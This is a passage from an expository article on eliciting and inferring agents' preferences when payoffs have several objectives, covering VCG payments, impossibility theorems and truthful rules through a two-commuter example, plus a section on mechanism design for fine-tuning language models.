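# Inferring and eliciting other agents' utility functions when payoffs have several objectives

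## Vector payoffs, private preferences and the two questions

In a multi-objective multi-agent system, several decision-makers, or agents, act in a shared environment, and each cares about more than one aspect of the result. Commuters care about the fare and the travel time. A government planning road works cares about their cost and the traffic delays they cause. Agents may be people, companies, or programs acting for either. Two agents can receive the same result and disagree about how good it is because they weigh its parts differently. These weights are usually private, so anyone who wants to choose well for a group or predict what another agent will do has to find them out, and the agents may have reasons to mislead.

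Designers of learning programs often avoid the problem by combining all the objectives into one number before training. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir. The engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a reward for the power produced and a penalty for every period in which farmers go short of water, then trains the program, checks its behaviour, and adjusts the numbers until that behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineer ends up guessing at trade-offs that the government should make, and that training has to start again whenever the government changes its mind. They prefer to keep the objectives separate and bring in preferences explicitly.

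### Two commuters

When objectives are kept separate, an agent's total payoff is a *return vector*, a list with one number for each objective. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, illustrates this with a game in which two commuters making the same journey each choose a taxi or the train. The taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time. If both choose it, they split the fare and pay 10 each. A train ticket costs 5, and the journey takes 30 units of time. Commuters want to minimise both cost and time, so the payoffs are negative: (−10, −10) for a shared taxi, (−20, −10) for a taxi alone and (−5, −30) for the train.

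A *utility function* turns a return vector into a single number that ranks outcomes. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each objective by a *preference weight* and adds the results, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. With two objectives, a traveller who puts weight w on cost puts 1 − w on time. The train is then worth −5w − 30(1 − w), or −(30 − 25w). The shared taxi is worth −10 for every w because its cost and time are equal. The two options tie when 30 − 25w = 10, at w = 0.8. The traveller prefers the shared taxi below that weight and the train above it.

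Let traveller X have a weight of 0.7 on cost, and let Y, who minds money far more than time, have 0.95.

| Option | Cost | Time | Utility at weight w | For X (w = 0.7) | For Y (w = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taxi | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Taxi alone | 20 | 10 | −(10 + 10w) | −17 | −19.5 |
| Train | 5 | 30 | −(30 − 25w) | −12.5 | −6.25 |

Part of this ranking needs no knowledge of anybody's weights. A taxi alone takes as long as a shared one and costs more, so nobody who dislikes paying would pick it over the shared ride. The shared taxi and the train, on the other hand, each win on one objective. They form the *Pareto front*: the outcomes that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another. Private preferences matter only for the choice along the front. (With different return vectors for different agents even the front becomes a matter of viewpoint, as Rădulescu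 and colleagues point out. If X takes a taxi alone while Y takes the train, Y's vector lies on the front and X's does not.)

If each traveller chooses independently, both take the train. Y prefers it whatever X does. X would take the taxi if Y did, but a taxi alone is worth −17 to X and the train is worth −12.5, so X follows Y. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither traveller gains by switching alone. X would still rather share a taxi but cannot make that happen alone.

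### One trip, or the average of many

Because commuters travel often, they can apply a utility function to their average result or to each trip. Under *scalarised expected returns* (SER) an agent averages the return vectors over many runs and applies the utility function to the average, u(E[r]). Under *expected scalarised returns* (ESR) the agent applies it to each run and then averages the utilities, E[u(r)]. A commuter who has to stay within a monthly travel budget and be punctual on at least three days in four should use SER, because those requirements apply to the month as a whole. One who must never be late has to judge every trip separately and should use ESR.

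For linear utility functions, the choice of criterion makes no difference. Suppose X shares a taxi on half of all days and takes the train on the rest. The average return vector is (−7.5, −20), which has a utility of −11.25 at w = 0.7. The average of the two daily utilities, −10 and −12.5, is also −11.25. The results match because E[w·r] = w·E[r]. In *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) use this identity to prove that the two criteria are equivalent in any finite game with linear utilities.

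SER and ESR can differ when the utility function is nonlinear. Suppose a commuter who alternates between taxi and train in the same way gets a utility of 1 for a journey time of at most 20 and 0 otherwise. The average time is exactly 20, so SER gives 1. ESR instead averages the utilities of 1 on taxi days and 0 on train days, which gives 0.5.

The gap can decide whether a stable outcome exists. In the 2020 paper, two players receive the same pair of numbers. The first player adds their squares, which favours lopsided pairs, and the second multiplies them, which favours balanced ones. Suppose the second player always plays "middle" while the first tosses a coin between "left" and "right", so that (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equally likely. Judged play by play, this is worth 10 to the first player and 3 to the second, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Judged on the average, (2,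 2), it is worth 8 to the first player, who would get 10 by always playing "left". The second player would then want to restore the balance, and the first to upset it again, so the game has no Nash equilibrium under SER. Rădulescu (2024), in *The World is a Multi-Objective Multi-Agent System*, reports a later finding that even when equilibria exist under both criteria, the two sets may have no members in common.

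If utilities are non-linear, an observer (anyone inferring an agent's utility function from its behaviour) must therefore work out both the function and the point at which the agent applies it. The commuters' weights are linear, so an observer doesn't need to know where they apply the function.

### Shared and private utility functions

Whether an agent should be open about its preferences depends on whose utility function the group serves. In what Rădulescu and colleagues call the team-utility setting, all the agents share one utility function, as robots that belong to one company or the players of a football team might. The function may be unknown at the start, but finding it is a technical matter of asking the right questions. The survey cites work by Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues that estimated it well from answers to preference queries and the assumption that more of each objective is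 never worse. Nobody has a motive to answer falsely. If both commuters had a weight of 0.7, honest reports would put them in the shared taxi, and a lie could only move them to the train, leaving each of them, including the liar, 2.5 worse off.

Individual utility functions change this even when everybody receives the same return vector. In the survey's example, an online role-playing game, a quest brings every member of the party the same expected experience points, currency and equipment, but one player is short of money and another wants to advance, so they favour different quests. Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *MOMALAND*, a collection of benchmark environments for learning agents of this kind. With a single user or a team utility, both sides benefit from sharing preferences openly, but with individual utilities an agent can gain an advantage by modelling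 its opponents' utility functions, so the others may do better to hide their preferences.

Agents with different utility functions may have no reason to hide them. For example, two commuters with weights of 0.6 and 0.7 both want the taxi, so they have no conflict. Agents start to benefit from secrecy when they disagree about which point on the Pareto front to choose and someone will act on what they say.

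### A lie that pays under averaging

A planner chooses one mode of travel for both travellers. The planner asks each traveller for a weight on cost, takes the mean, and picks the mode that a traveller with that mean weight would prefer. This is the taxi if the mean is below 0.8 and the train otherwise.

This rule is reasonable. Both travellers receive the same return vector r, so with linear utilities their total utility is w_X·r + w_Y·r, which is twice the utility of r at the average weights. If both report honestly, the planner therefore picks the mode with the higher total. This total is meaningful only if X's and Y's units of utility are comparable, which scaling everyone's weights to sum to one assumes but does not show. Rădulescu and colleagues suggest much the same procedure in their survey: estimate each agent's weights, average them, and use the result to select a "default compromise",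 which the agents may then try to improve by negotiation.

If X and Y honestly report 0.7 and 0.95, the mean is 0.825 and the planner chooses the train. If X instead reports 0.5, the mean drops to 0.725 and the planner chooses the taxi. X's utility then rises by 2.5, from −12.5 to −10, while Y's falls by 3.75, from −6.25 to −10. Their total utility falls from −18.75 to −20, so the lie shifts a benefit from Y to X and also leaves the pair worse off by the planner's own measure.

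X can do this without knowing anything about Y, and without risk. If X reports 0.5, the mean cannot exceed 0.75, even if Y also exaggerates and claims to care only about money. In fact, any traveller who prefers the taxi can force it by reporting a weight below 0.6. Once travellers understand this, the pair takes the taxi whenever either of them wants it, and the planner's average no longer balances their preferences. Taxi-lovers have this power only because the threshold of 0.8 is nearer to 1 than to 0. If fares and timetables put the threshold at 0.2, travellers who prefer the train would have the same power.

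Economists call the planner's procedure a *mechanism*, which is a rule that turns what agents report or do into an outcome, and sometimes payments. A mechanism is *truthful*, or strategyproof, if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Averaging is not truthful, because X can gain by lying. The planner might remove that gain by charging X for changing the decision, but the averaging rule has no payments.

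### The two questions

Near the end of their survey, in a passage on modelling opponents, Rădulescu and colleagues consider agents that can gain from such lies. They expect an agent's utility function to be a good predictor of its behaviour, perhaps even a sufficient one, so other agents, and not only a planner, have a reason to want to know it. A single user can be asked for their utility function, but when several users with conflicting interests each have their own, some of them might lie. They therefore pose two questions for future research. Can we design mechanisms that make agents truthful about their preferences over return vectors? If not, can we estimate their utility functions solely from their behaviour in a multi-objective decision problem?

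The words "if not" make the second question depend on the answer to the first. A planner with a truthful mechanism can trust agents' reports and has little need to infer their weights from behaviour. Without one, the planner has to rely on what agents do, and a traveller's choices narrow the weight only to a range. If X also knows that the planner will estimate the weights from past trips, as the survey's default compromise would require, then X has the same motive to choose misleading trips as to give a misleading report. Misleading trips are harder to fake than misleading reports, which gives some hope that X's choices will be honest but doesn't prove it.

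The first question had already been partly answered by 2019. The survey cites truthful mechanisms that use payments and work for particular kinds of utility function, including linear ones. It also identifies two gaps.

Agents may be willing to report their preferences truthfully but unable to do so. The usual mechanisms need exact statements of preference, and the survey gives the example of a seriously ill patient who has to weigh the chance of a cure against side effects. Few people could write down a formula for that trade-off, even if the mechanism gave them no reason to lie.

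The other gap is the case where everybody knows the return vectors and only the preferences are hidden. Rădulescu and colleagues knew of no work on whether truthful mechanisms exist for this case, and thought that actively querying the agents might help. The commuter example fits this case because fares and timetables are public and the planner lacks only a pair of weights.

Five years later, Felten and colleagues, who include all four of the survey's authors, describe conflicting preferences and the incentive to conceal them as "still very much open challenges", and suggest negotiation and social contracts as possible approaches. They add a complication that the survey had mentioned only briefly, which is that a program acting for a person may have to learn what its user wants while also learning how to act among rivals. To their knowledge, nobody had yet studied the two together.

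Rădulescu's October 2024 overview is no more conclusive. It includes payments that induce agents to reveal their utilities truthfully in its list of recognised solution concepts. It treats an opponent's utility as private information and describes the case of individual rewards with unknown utility functions as an important open challenge. One method it covers lets a player predict how an opponent will learn without knowing the opponent's utility function, which is useful to the player but leaves the function unknown.

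These assessments all come from within multi-objective learning. Economists had been proving theorems about truthful reporting for decades before the survey appeared, and several of those theorems apply to the two commuters almost unchanged.

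## Theory: truthful reports when payments are possible

The averaging rule rewards exaggeration, and the *revelation principle* narrows the search for a better procedure. As Nisan and Ronen (2011) state it in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, every mechanism in which all agents have a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do) has an equivalent truthful mechanism. This holds even if the original mechanism uses several rounds of questions or a bargaining stage. The designer builds the truthful mechanism by asking agents for their preferences and then playing each agent's dominant strategy in the original mechanism on that agent's behalf. If an agent could gain by lying to the new mechanism, the agent could also have gained by abandoning a dominant strategy in the original, which is impossible.

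Under the averaging rule, each traveller's dominant strategy is to exaggerate as much as possible. If the planner exaggerates for them, nobody can gain by lying, but X and Y still end up in the taxi, so the principle doesn't fix a bad rule. The planner can still use it to rule out outcomes, because if no truthful mechanism produces the outcome the planner wants, no procedure with dominant strategies does either.

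### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

With payments, the planner can do better. The standard method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists who published its parts between 1961 and 1973. Let v_i(o) be the value of outcome o to agent i, in money, and let b_i(o) be the value the agent reports. If the agent pays t_i, its utility is v_i(o) − t_i. Economists call this form *quasi-linear* because money enters as a separate term and each unit of it is always worth the same.

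The planner chooses the outcome o* with the highest reported total, Σ b_i(o). Agent i then pays

t_i = h_i − Σ_{j≠i} b_j(o*),

where h_i may depend on the other agents' reports but not on i's own. The usual choice for h_i is the highest total that the others could have had if the planner had ignored i's preferences. With that choice, each agent pays exactly the loss that its preferences impose on the others.

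The proof that honesty is dominant takes a few lines. Substituting the payment into agent i's utility gives

v_i(o*) + Σ_{j≠i} b_j(o*) − h_i.

Agent i cannot influence h_i, so its report affects its payoff only through the choice of o*. It wants the planner to maximise its own true value plus the others' reported values. The planner maximises i's reported value plus the others' reported values. These sums are the same when i reports truthfully, whether or not the others do.

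The simplest case is an auction of one item in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The winner deprives the runner-up of the item and pays what the runner-up said it was worth.

### The commuters pay for their influence

Cost is one of the objectives, so dividing each commuter's utility by their weight on cost converts it to money. X's utility becomes −cost − (0.3/0.7) × time, so X would pay about 0.43 to save one unit of time, while Y would pay about 0.05.

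| | Shared taxi | Train | Preference, in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (w = 0.7) | −14.29 | −17.86 | Taxi, by 3.57 |
| Y (w = 0.95) | −10.53 | −6.58 | Train, by 3.95 |
| Total | −24.81 | −24.44 | Train, by 0.38 |

The planner chooses the train. X pays nothing because Y alone would also have taken the train. Y pays 3.57, the amount X loses by not taking the taxi. This calculation leaves out Y's preferences but keeps Y's half of the fare. Even after paying, Y is 0.38 better off than in the taxi.

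Suppose X reports 0.5, the lie that worked under averaging. The taxi then appears to be worth 15 more to X than the train, so the planner chooses it and charges X the 3.95 that Y loses. At X's true weight, that payment lowers X's utility by 0.7 × 3.95 = 2.76. X gains only 2.5 from the taxi, so the lie leaves X worse off by 0.26.

This mechanism maximises the sum of money values, whereas the averaging rule aimed to maximise the sum of raw utilities. Both sums favour the train for X and Y, but they favour different options if Y's weight is 0.91. Y then prefers the train by 2.75 in raw utility, which is more than the 2.5 by which X prefers the taxi. In money, Y's preference is worth only 3.02 and X's is worth 3.57, so VCG picks the taxi. Converting utility to money favours whoever minds spending money less, and a planner who wants to count the travellers equally may object to that.

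Such a planner can use payments to make the averaging rule truthful. When X reports 0.7, Y gets the train by reporting at least 0.9. The planner can charge Y 2.78, which is what the train would be worth to a traveller whose weight is exactly 0.9. Y's true value is 3.95, so Y accepts, while anyone with a weight below 0.9 would rather have the taxi than pay. This works because each traveller has one private number, and a lower weight on cost can only push the planner towards quicker modes. Leucci, Mamageishvili and Penna (2017), in *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate*, note that truthfulness is a less stringent requirement in such one-number settings. Kevin Roberts proved that if agents may instead value three or more outcomes in any way at all, payments can make only affine maximisers truthful. These are VCG mechanisms with a fixed multiplier for each agent and a fixed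 bonus for each outcome. The planner has to set the multipliers in advance, so they cannot be the private preference weights.

### Where the money goes

Y's payment of 3.57 has to go to someone outside the group. If X receives it, X has a reason to overstate the value of the taxi. By reporting a weight of 0.692, X would raise Y's payment to 3.90 without changing the planner's choice. If Y gets the money back, Y can again influence the choice without paying. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. When agents' valuations can vary freely, no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy, always pick the outcome with the highest total value and always balance its budget. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found in 1979 that the budget can balance if honesty only has to be best on average, given shared beliefs about the other agents'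 preferences and assuming those agents are honest.

If participation is voluntary, the planner may also have to run a deficit. Suppose the train is the default and Y may refuse any change. A traveller with a weight of two-thirds on cost gains 5 from the taxi, more than Y's loss of 3.95, so the switch is worth making. To keep both honest, the planner has to charge this traveller Y's loss and pay Y this traveller's gain, which leaves a deficit of 1.05. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that if two parties are each unsure whether a trade is worthwhile, no mechanism can always complete the worthwhile trades, keep both parties willing to take part and operate without outside money. Their result holds even under the weaker standard of honesty.

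### Payments inside a non-linear utility function

Non-linear utility does not by itself invalidate the proof of truthfulness. Suppose a traveller's satisfaction with a journey, measured in money, is a non-linear function of its fare and time, and the traveller's overall utility is this satisfaction minus the planner's charge. The value v_i(o) is then that function applied to the return vector. The proof only needs v_i(o) to be a number for each outcome, so it holds unchanged under both SER and ESR. Under SER, however, a single trip has no separate value, so the planner would have to treat the whole month's pattern of travel as the outcome.

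Truthful reporting can fail when the charge counts as part of the cost objective inside the utility function. A strict spending limit is a simple example. Suppose a coach is added to the choice of modes, and a traveller values the coach 6 above the train and the taxi 10 above the train, but cannot pay the planner more than 5.

Under VCG, the others' reports in effect set a price for each mode, and the planner gives the traveller the mode with the largest reported value minus price. Suppose the train is free. If the taxi's price is 4 and the coach's is 1, the traveller wants the taxi and must report a value for it at least 3 above the coach's to get it. If the prices are 6 and 5, the traveller can't afford the taxi and wants the coach, so the reported value for the taxi must be at most 1 above the coach's. No single report works in both cases, and the traveller doesn't know the prices when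 reporting, so truthful reporting is no longer a dominant strategy and no other strategy is dominant either.

With only two modes, the traveller could avoid this problem by reporting the highest charge at which the better mode would still be worth taking. With more modes, the amount the traveller would pay to move from one to another depends on how much the planner already charges, so no fixed list of values can express it. The problem does not arise with linear utility functions, because each unit of money paid reduces the traveller's utility by the same amount.

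### People who cannot state their utility function

Rădulescu and colleagues doubted that people could supply the exact functions that mechanisms require, even when they have no reason to lie. Firms may face the same difficulty. In *Multi-Attribute Vickrey Auctions when Utility Functions are Unknown*, Máhr and de Weerdt argue that bidders sometimes find it hard to express a service's non-price attributes as a cost.

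*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2025) replaces the exact statement with a series of comparisons. Agents have private costs that are linear in known features of the outcome, as the commuters' utilities are linear in fare and time. The planner asks each agent to choose between pairs of outcomes, picked to reveal the most about the unknown coefficients. Honest answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which an agent prefers a to a′ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(u(a) − u(a′))). If X's utility is in money, X would choose the taxi over the train about 97% of the time. The planner estimates the coefficients that make the answers most likely, then applies the VCG outcome and payment rules to the estimates.

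The estimates contain errors, so truthfulness holds only approximately. With probability at least 1 − δ, an agent's gain from answering dishonestly is at most proportional to d√(log(1/δ)/K), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of coefficients and K the number of questions. Halving this bound takes about four times as many questions. The same bound limits what an honest agent can lose by taking part. It doesn't grow with the number of possible outcomes. This matters in Landolt and colleagues' intended application, where a grid operator asks households to shift their heating or laundry and the amounts vary continuously.

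Their result resolves the doubt raised in the survey for people who can compare options but cannot calculate, as long as their preferences are linear, their utility is measured in money, and the planner knows how noisy their choices are. The seriously ill patient described in the survey may meet none of these conditions.

### Lies about vectors

So far, everybody has known the return vectors, and agents have hidden only how they weigh the objectives. Much of the work that the survey cites on mechanisms with several objectives concerns agents who misreport the vectors themselves, such as a taxi company that promises a ten-minute journey when it needs fifteen, or a contractor who inflates costs in a road-maintenance tender. A payment rule that prevents such lies does not necessarily stop X from misreporting a preference over vectors.

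In *Utilitarian Mechanism Design for Multiobjective Optimization*, Grandoni, Krysta and colleagues (2014) study problems in which a planner optimises one objective and keeps the others within budgets. In a typical case, the planner wants the cheapest set of links that connects every point of a network, subject to a limit on total delay. Only each link's owner knows its cost and delay. Owners may claim any cost and may overstate the delay, perhaps to save on operations, but they cannot promise a shorter delay than they can deliver.

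Plain VCG would require the planner to solve such problems exactly, which is often too slow. Grandoni and colleagues instead use monotone algorithms, in which a selected link stays selected if its owner improves the offer. For this kind of problem, monotonicity guarantees that there are payments that make honesty a dominant strategy. For any ε > 0, their main method finds a solution within a factor 1 + ε of the best while exceeding each budget by at most the same factor. It covers spanning trees, shortest paths, matchings and several kinds of auction, always with a fixed number of budgets. For general matchings, honesty is dominant only with high probability, because the algorithm is randomised and can fail. A separate method for spanning trees with one budget never exceeds that budget.

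The survey describes this work as a mechanism for individual utility functions in which all objectives but one must reach a threshold. In the paper, however, the budgets are part of the planner's problem, and the agents' private information is the costs and delays of their own links. The result covers agents who misreport these costs and delays but does not address agents who misstate their thresholds.

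*Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) reviews an auction designed by the economist Yeon-Koo Che, in which sellers offer a combination of price and quality and the buyer ranks the offers by an announced score. The highest score wins, but the winner only has to match the second-best score. Suppose a buyer with X's weights hires either a taxi firm, whose true offer is 10 for a ten-minute journey, or a railway that offers 5 for thirty minutes. The scores are −10 and −12.5. The taxi firm wins and may raise its price to 13.57, where its own score drops to −12.5. It has no reason to lie, because its bid affects only whether it wins, and the railway's score determines how much it can charge.

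Pla, Lopez and Murillo (2012), in *Multi Criteria Operators for Multi-attribute Auctions*, studied which scoring functions permit such payments. According to Rădulescu and colleagues, they found that the function must return a real number, increase in every objective and, for given attributes, match each score to exactly one cost. The last condition lets the auctioneer calculate a payment from the second-best score. If the function ignored all prices below 15, for example, the taxi firm's payment would be undefined. Pla, López and colleagues also distinguish attributes that can be checked after the event from those that cannot, in *Multi-Attribute Auctions with Different Types of Attributes*.

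The auction does not ensure that the buyer reports its own preferences truthfully. The buyer has to announce the scoring function before the bidding, and the auction is efficient only if that function expresses the buyer's full utility function. A buyer who can guess the bids gains by announcing a weight of 0.79 on cost instead of the true weight of 0.7. The taxi firm still wins, but the buyer pays it 10.32 instead of 13.57.

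A third line of work uses the vectors directly instead of a score. In *Mechanism Design for Maximum Vectors* (Angel and Bampis, 2019), each agent has a vector in which larger numbers are better, and the planner wants to find all the vectors that no other vector dominates. Agents benefit from being in this set, so without payments they would all report infinitely large values on every coordinate. Payments are also vectors, and an agent's utility is its true vector minus its payment. An honest agent's utility must never be negative on any coordinate.

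Angel and Bampis show that no payment rule makes honesty dominant here. Suppose three agents report (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The third can pay at most what it reported. If both parts of its payment exceed 1, an agent whose true vector is (2, 2) can claim slightly less than that payment, remain undominated and pay less. If the first part is 1 or lower, an agent whose true vector is (1, 2.5) gains by lying. It gets nothing if it reports honestly, because (1, 3) dominates its vector, but by claiming (2, 2) it enters the undominated set and makes a profit. The same argument works with the coordinates swapped.

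Angel and Bampis achieve a weaker guarantee when no two agents have the same value on any coordinate. They give payments that make honesty best for each agent as long as everyone else is honest, and they prove that no other payments do this. They can drop the condition on ties if the planner also accepts vectors that another agent matches on one coordinate and beats on the rest.

Their definition of "best" is weak, though. A lie counts as profitable only if it improves the agent's utility vector without making any coordinate worse. Take an agent with the vector (4, 2) who faces rivals with (3, 1) and (1, 3). The mechanism may charge it (1, 1), which leaves (3, 1). If the agent claims (3.5, 0.5) instead, it stays in the set and pays (3, 0), which leaves (1, 2). Neither result dominates the other, so the lie does not count as profitable. But an agent that puts a weight of 0.2 on the first coordinate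 and 0.8 on the second values the honest result at 1.4 and the dishonest one at 1.8. The guarantee therefore does not cover agents with private preferences over vectors.

### Approximate planners and unequal burdens

The VCG proof assumes that the planner finds the exact best outcome. This is easy with two commuters and two modes, but the number of possible outcomes grows quickly with the number of agents, so planners use approximations. Nisan and Ronen show how this can go wrong, using the example of an auction in which the second-highest bidder wins the item and pays the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob gets it for $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, but Bob would then want to bid below Alice, so the result depends on how well each guesses the other's bid.

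The auction is deliberately crude, but the problem is widespread. Nisan and Ronen prove that in auctions of several items with bids on bundles, a VCG mechanism with an approximate algorithm can be truthful only if it sometimes withholds an item from the one agent who wants it. As a partial remedy, they let agents submit alternative inputs for the algorithm to try alongside their honest reports. Under VCG payments, an agent has reason to lie only if the lie would lead the algorithm to an allocation with a higher total value, so an agent who suspects that a lie would help can submit it as an alternative input and still report honestly.

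VCG is also designed only for planners who want to optimise a total. For some problems, though, no truthful mechanism does much better than VCG even when the planner wants to spare the worst-off agent. Leucci and colleagues study a planner who buys a path through a network whose links belong to n agents, and who wants to minimise the largest cost borne by any one agent. They prove that no truthful mechanism, even with unlimited computing time, can guarantee a result better than n times the optimum. VCG, which minimises the total cost, already achieves that factor.

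### Decisions that follow one another

Commuters choose repeatedly, and one choice can affect the next. If the pair buys a monthly rail pass, later train journeys cost less, and X's preferences may also change during the month. Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki extended VCG to such cases in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (2010). In each period, the agents report what they have just learned about their own preferences, and the planner takes the action that maximises their expected total value from then on, with later periods discounted. Each agent pays for the loss that its presence in that period causes the others, both immediately and by closing off later options. If Y's report led to the rail pass, Y would pay for X's loss from missing today's taxi ride and the later ones that X is now likely to miss.

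Over time, each agent's net gain equals what its participation adds to the group's total. Reporting honestly is then each agent's best choice at every point, whatever has happened before, provided that the others will report honestly too. Honesty is not a dominant strategy, because an agent's future payoffs depend on the others' future reports. The mechanism also requires quasi-linear utilities and private information that develops independently across agents.

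This takes a lot of computation, because the planner must find the best long-run plan for the whole group and, for each agent, the best one for the group without that agent. Learning programs usually find only approximate plans, so Nisan and Ronen's warning fully applies to the systems the survey discusses.

### Charging groups for their influence on a language model

Since 2024, several researchers have applied these payments to cases where the outcome being chosen is a language model. Developers often adjust such models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to score answers as they would, and training moves the language model towards answers with high scores. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as the departments of a company, that share one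 adjusted model but want different things from it. Each group reports its size and its reward model. The provider trains the model to maximise the groups' total expected reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group's true scores are not all equal and none is zero, some lie gives it a better result than honesty, whatever the other groups report. The group reports a score below its true one for its least favourite answer, much as X reported 0.5 to exaggerate a dislike of slow journeys.

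Their payment follows the VCG pattern. The provider calculates how well the other groups would have done, penalty included, with a model trained without group i, and charges i the difference between that and how well they do with the actual model. Reporting both size and preferences truthfully is then a dominant strategy, and no honest group loses by taking part. For common forms of the penalty, any other truthful payment rule differs from this one only by an amount that the group's own report cannot affect. If the reward models the provider receives have errors of up to ε in every score, a group of size n can gain at most 2nε by lying about its preferences.

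An exact calculation needs one additional training run for every group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare versions saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but gives up the strict guarantee of truthfulness. Stopping the additional runs early keeps the guarantee, but the provider may then owe money to a group.

They tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, with two simulated groups at a time. One pair wanted harmlessness and humour from an assistant, and the other wanted faithfulness and general quality in summaries of Reddit posts. The provider chose from a fixed set of blends of models trained for each goal. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its difference from the other group got a model it liked better, but its payment rose enough to make honesty the best choice in every setting. The theorem already guaranteed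 that honesty would be best, because the provider could search a fixed set exactly. The experiment adds evidence that groups can benefit from simple lies on real models when there are no payments.

The scheme also assumes that a group's utility is its reward minus its payment, after scaling every reward model to the same maximum or the same sum, so one unit of scaled reward must be worth the same amount of money to every group. The commuters' weights on cost gave an exchange rate between utility and money, but a reward model for humour contains no price. The method also works only for goals that add up across groups, so it cannot protect the worst-off group or maximise the product of the groups' utilities.

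*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) applies the same principle to individual labellers, the people who compare the answers. Each labeller reports an opinion as probabilities over answers and bears a cost equal to the harm the report does to the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists these designs alongside older schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that instead pay people for honest opinions nobody can check directly.

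Companies normally pay labellers, so a scheme that charges labellers for their influence would be hard to introduce. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider financial incentives often impractical and look for a truthful method without them. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points to research on where to build public facilities, in which a planner can get honest reports by choosing the median of the locations residents ask for.

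## Theory: truthful reports without payments

A planner often cannot charge for influence. Governments, for example, don't bill citizens for their views on a new road. Without payments, only the rule that turns reports into an outcome can keep a lie like X's from benefiting the liar.

### An impossibility theorem and its conditions

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that very few rules achieve this. Their theorem covers rules that use the agents' rankings, without chance, to pick an outcome. It assumes that each agent may rank the outcomes in any order and that the rule can produce at least three different outcomes. Under these conditions every truthful rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed agent always gets its favourite among the outcomes the rule can produce.

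The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two outcomes. Majority voting is truthful in that case, because a false vote can only help the outcome the voter likes less. X and Y have only two outcomes when they choose between taxi and train, but they need a fixed tie-breaking rule for when they disagree. If ties go to the taxi, they take it whenever either of them wants it. They reached the same result by exaggerating under averaging.

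Choosing outcomes by lottery helps only to a limited extent. A random rule is truthful if no agent can raise its expected utility by misreporting its ranking, whatever utility function produced that ranking. Gibbard showed in 1977 that with three or more outcomes and strict rankings, every truthful random rule is a lottery over simple rules. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) restates the result so that each simple rule either depends on only one agent's report or always chooses between the same two outcomes. If an outcome that every agent ranks first must also be chosen with certainty, only *random dictatorships* remain, in which the planner draws one agent, with probabilities fixed in advance, and chooses that agent's favourite outcome.

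These rules use only rankings, but also asking how strongly each agent feels would not give the planner a way around random dictatorship. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that if agents can have any utility function, truthful rules that respect unanimity are still random dictatorships. According to Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, even when agents may be indifferent between outcomes, the only reasonable rules are a weak form of random dictatorship.

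*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) examines how much a planner gains by excluding some utility functions. A truthful rule can choose an outcome with certainty when all but k agents rank it first, provided that every agent's utility gap between its first and second choices is at least k times the gap between its second and last. But if agents are nearly indifferent between their top two choices, no efficient truthful rule can guarantee a popular outcome a probability much higher than its share of first-place votes. Neighbouring options on a Pareto front are often nearly equal in value, so this restriction would seldom help the commuters.

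### Two objectives and the median

The theorem also does not apply when utilities are linear over two objectives, this time because some rankings are impossible. Suppose a bus is now also available, and Y travels with two newcomers, P and Q. The costs are per person.

| Option | Cost | Time | P (w = 0.5) | Q (w = 0.75) | Y (w = 0.95) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taxi | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −30 |
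| Bus | 7 | 17 | −12 | −9.5 | −7.5 | −29 |
| Train | 5 | 30 | −17.5 | −11.25 | −6.25 | −35 |

Each step down the table saves money but takes more time, and the second step is a worse trade than the first. Switching from taxi to bus saves 3 and takes 7 more units of time, while switching from bus to train saves only 2 and takes 13 more. A traveller who thinks the first switch isn't worth the extra time will think the same of the second. Once a traveller's utility starts to fall along the front, it therefore never rises again. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. For example, no weight on cost gives the ranking taxi, train, bus.

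The pattern depends on the front being concave, meaning here that each further saving adds more time than the last. If the bus took 25 units of time, the front would not be concave at that point. With linear utilities this is not a problem, because the bus would be nobody's favourite and the planner could remove it from the options.

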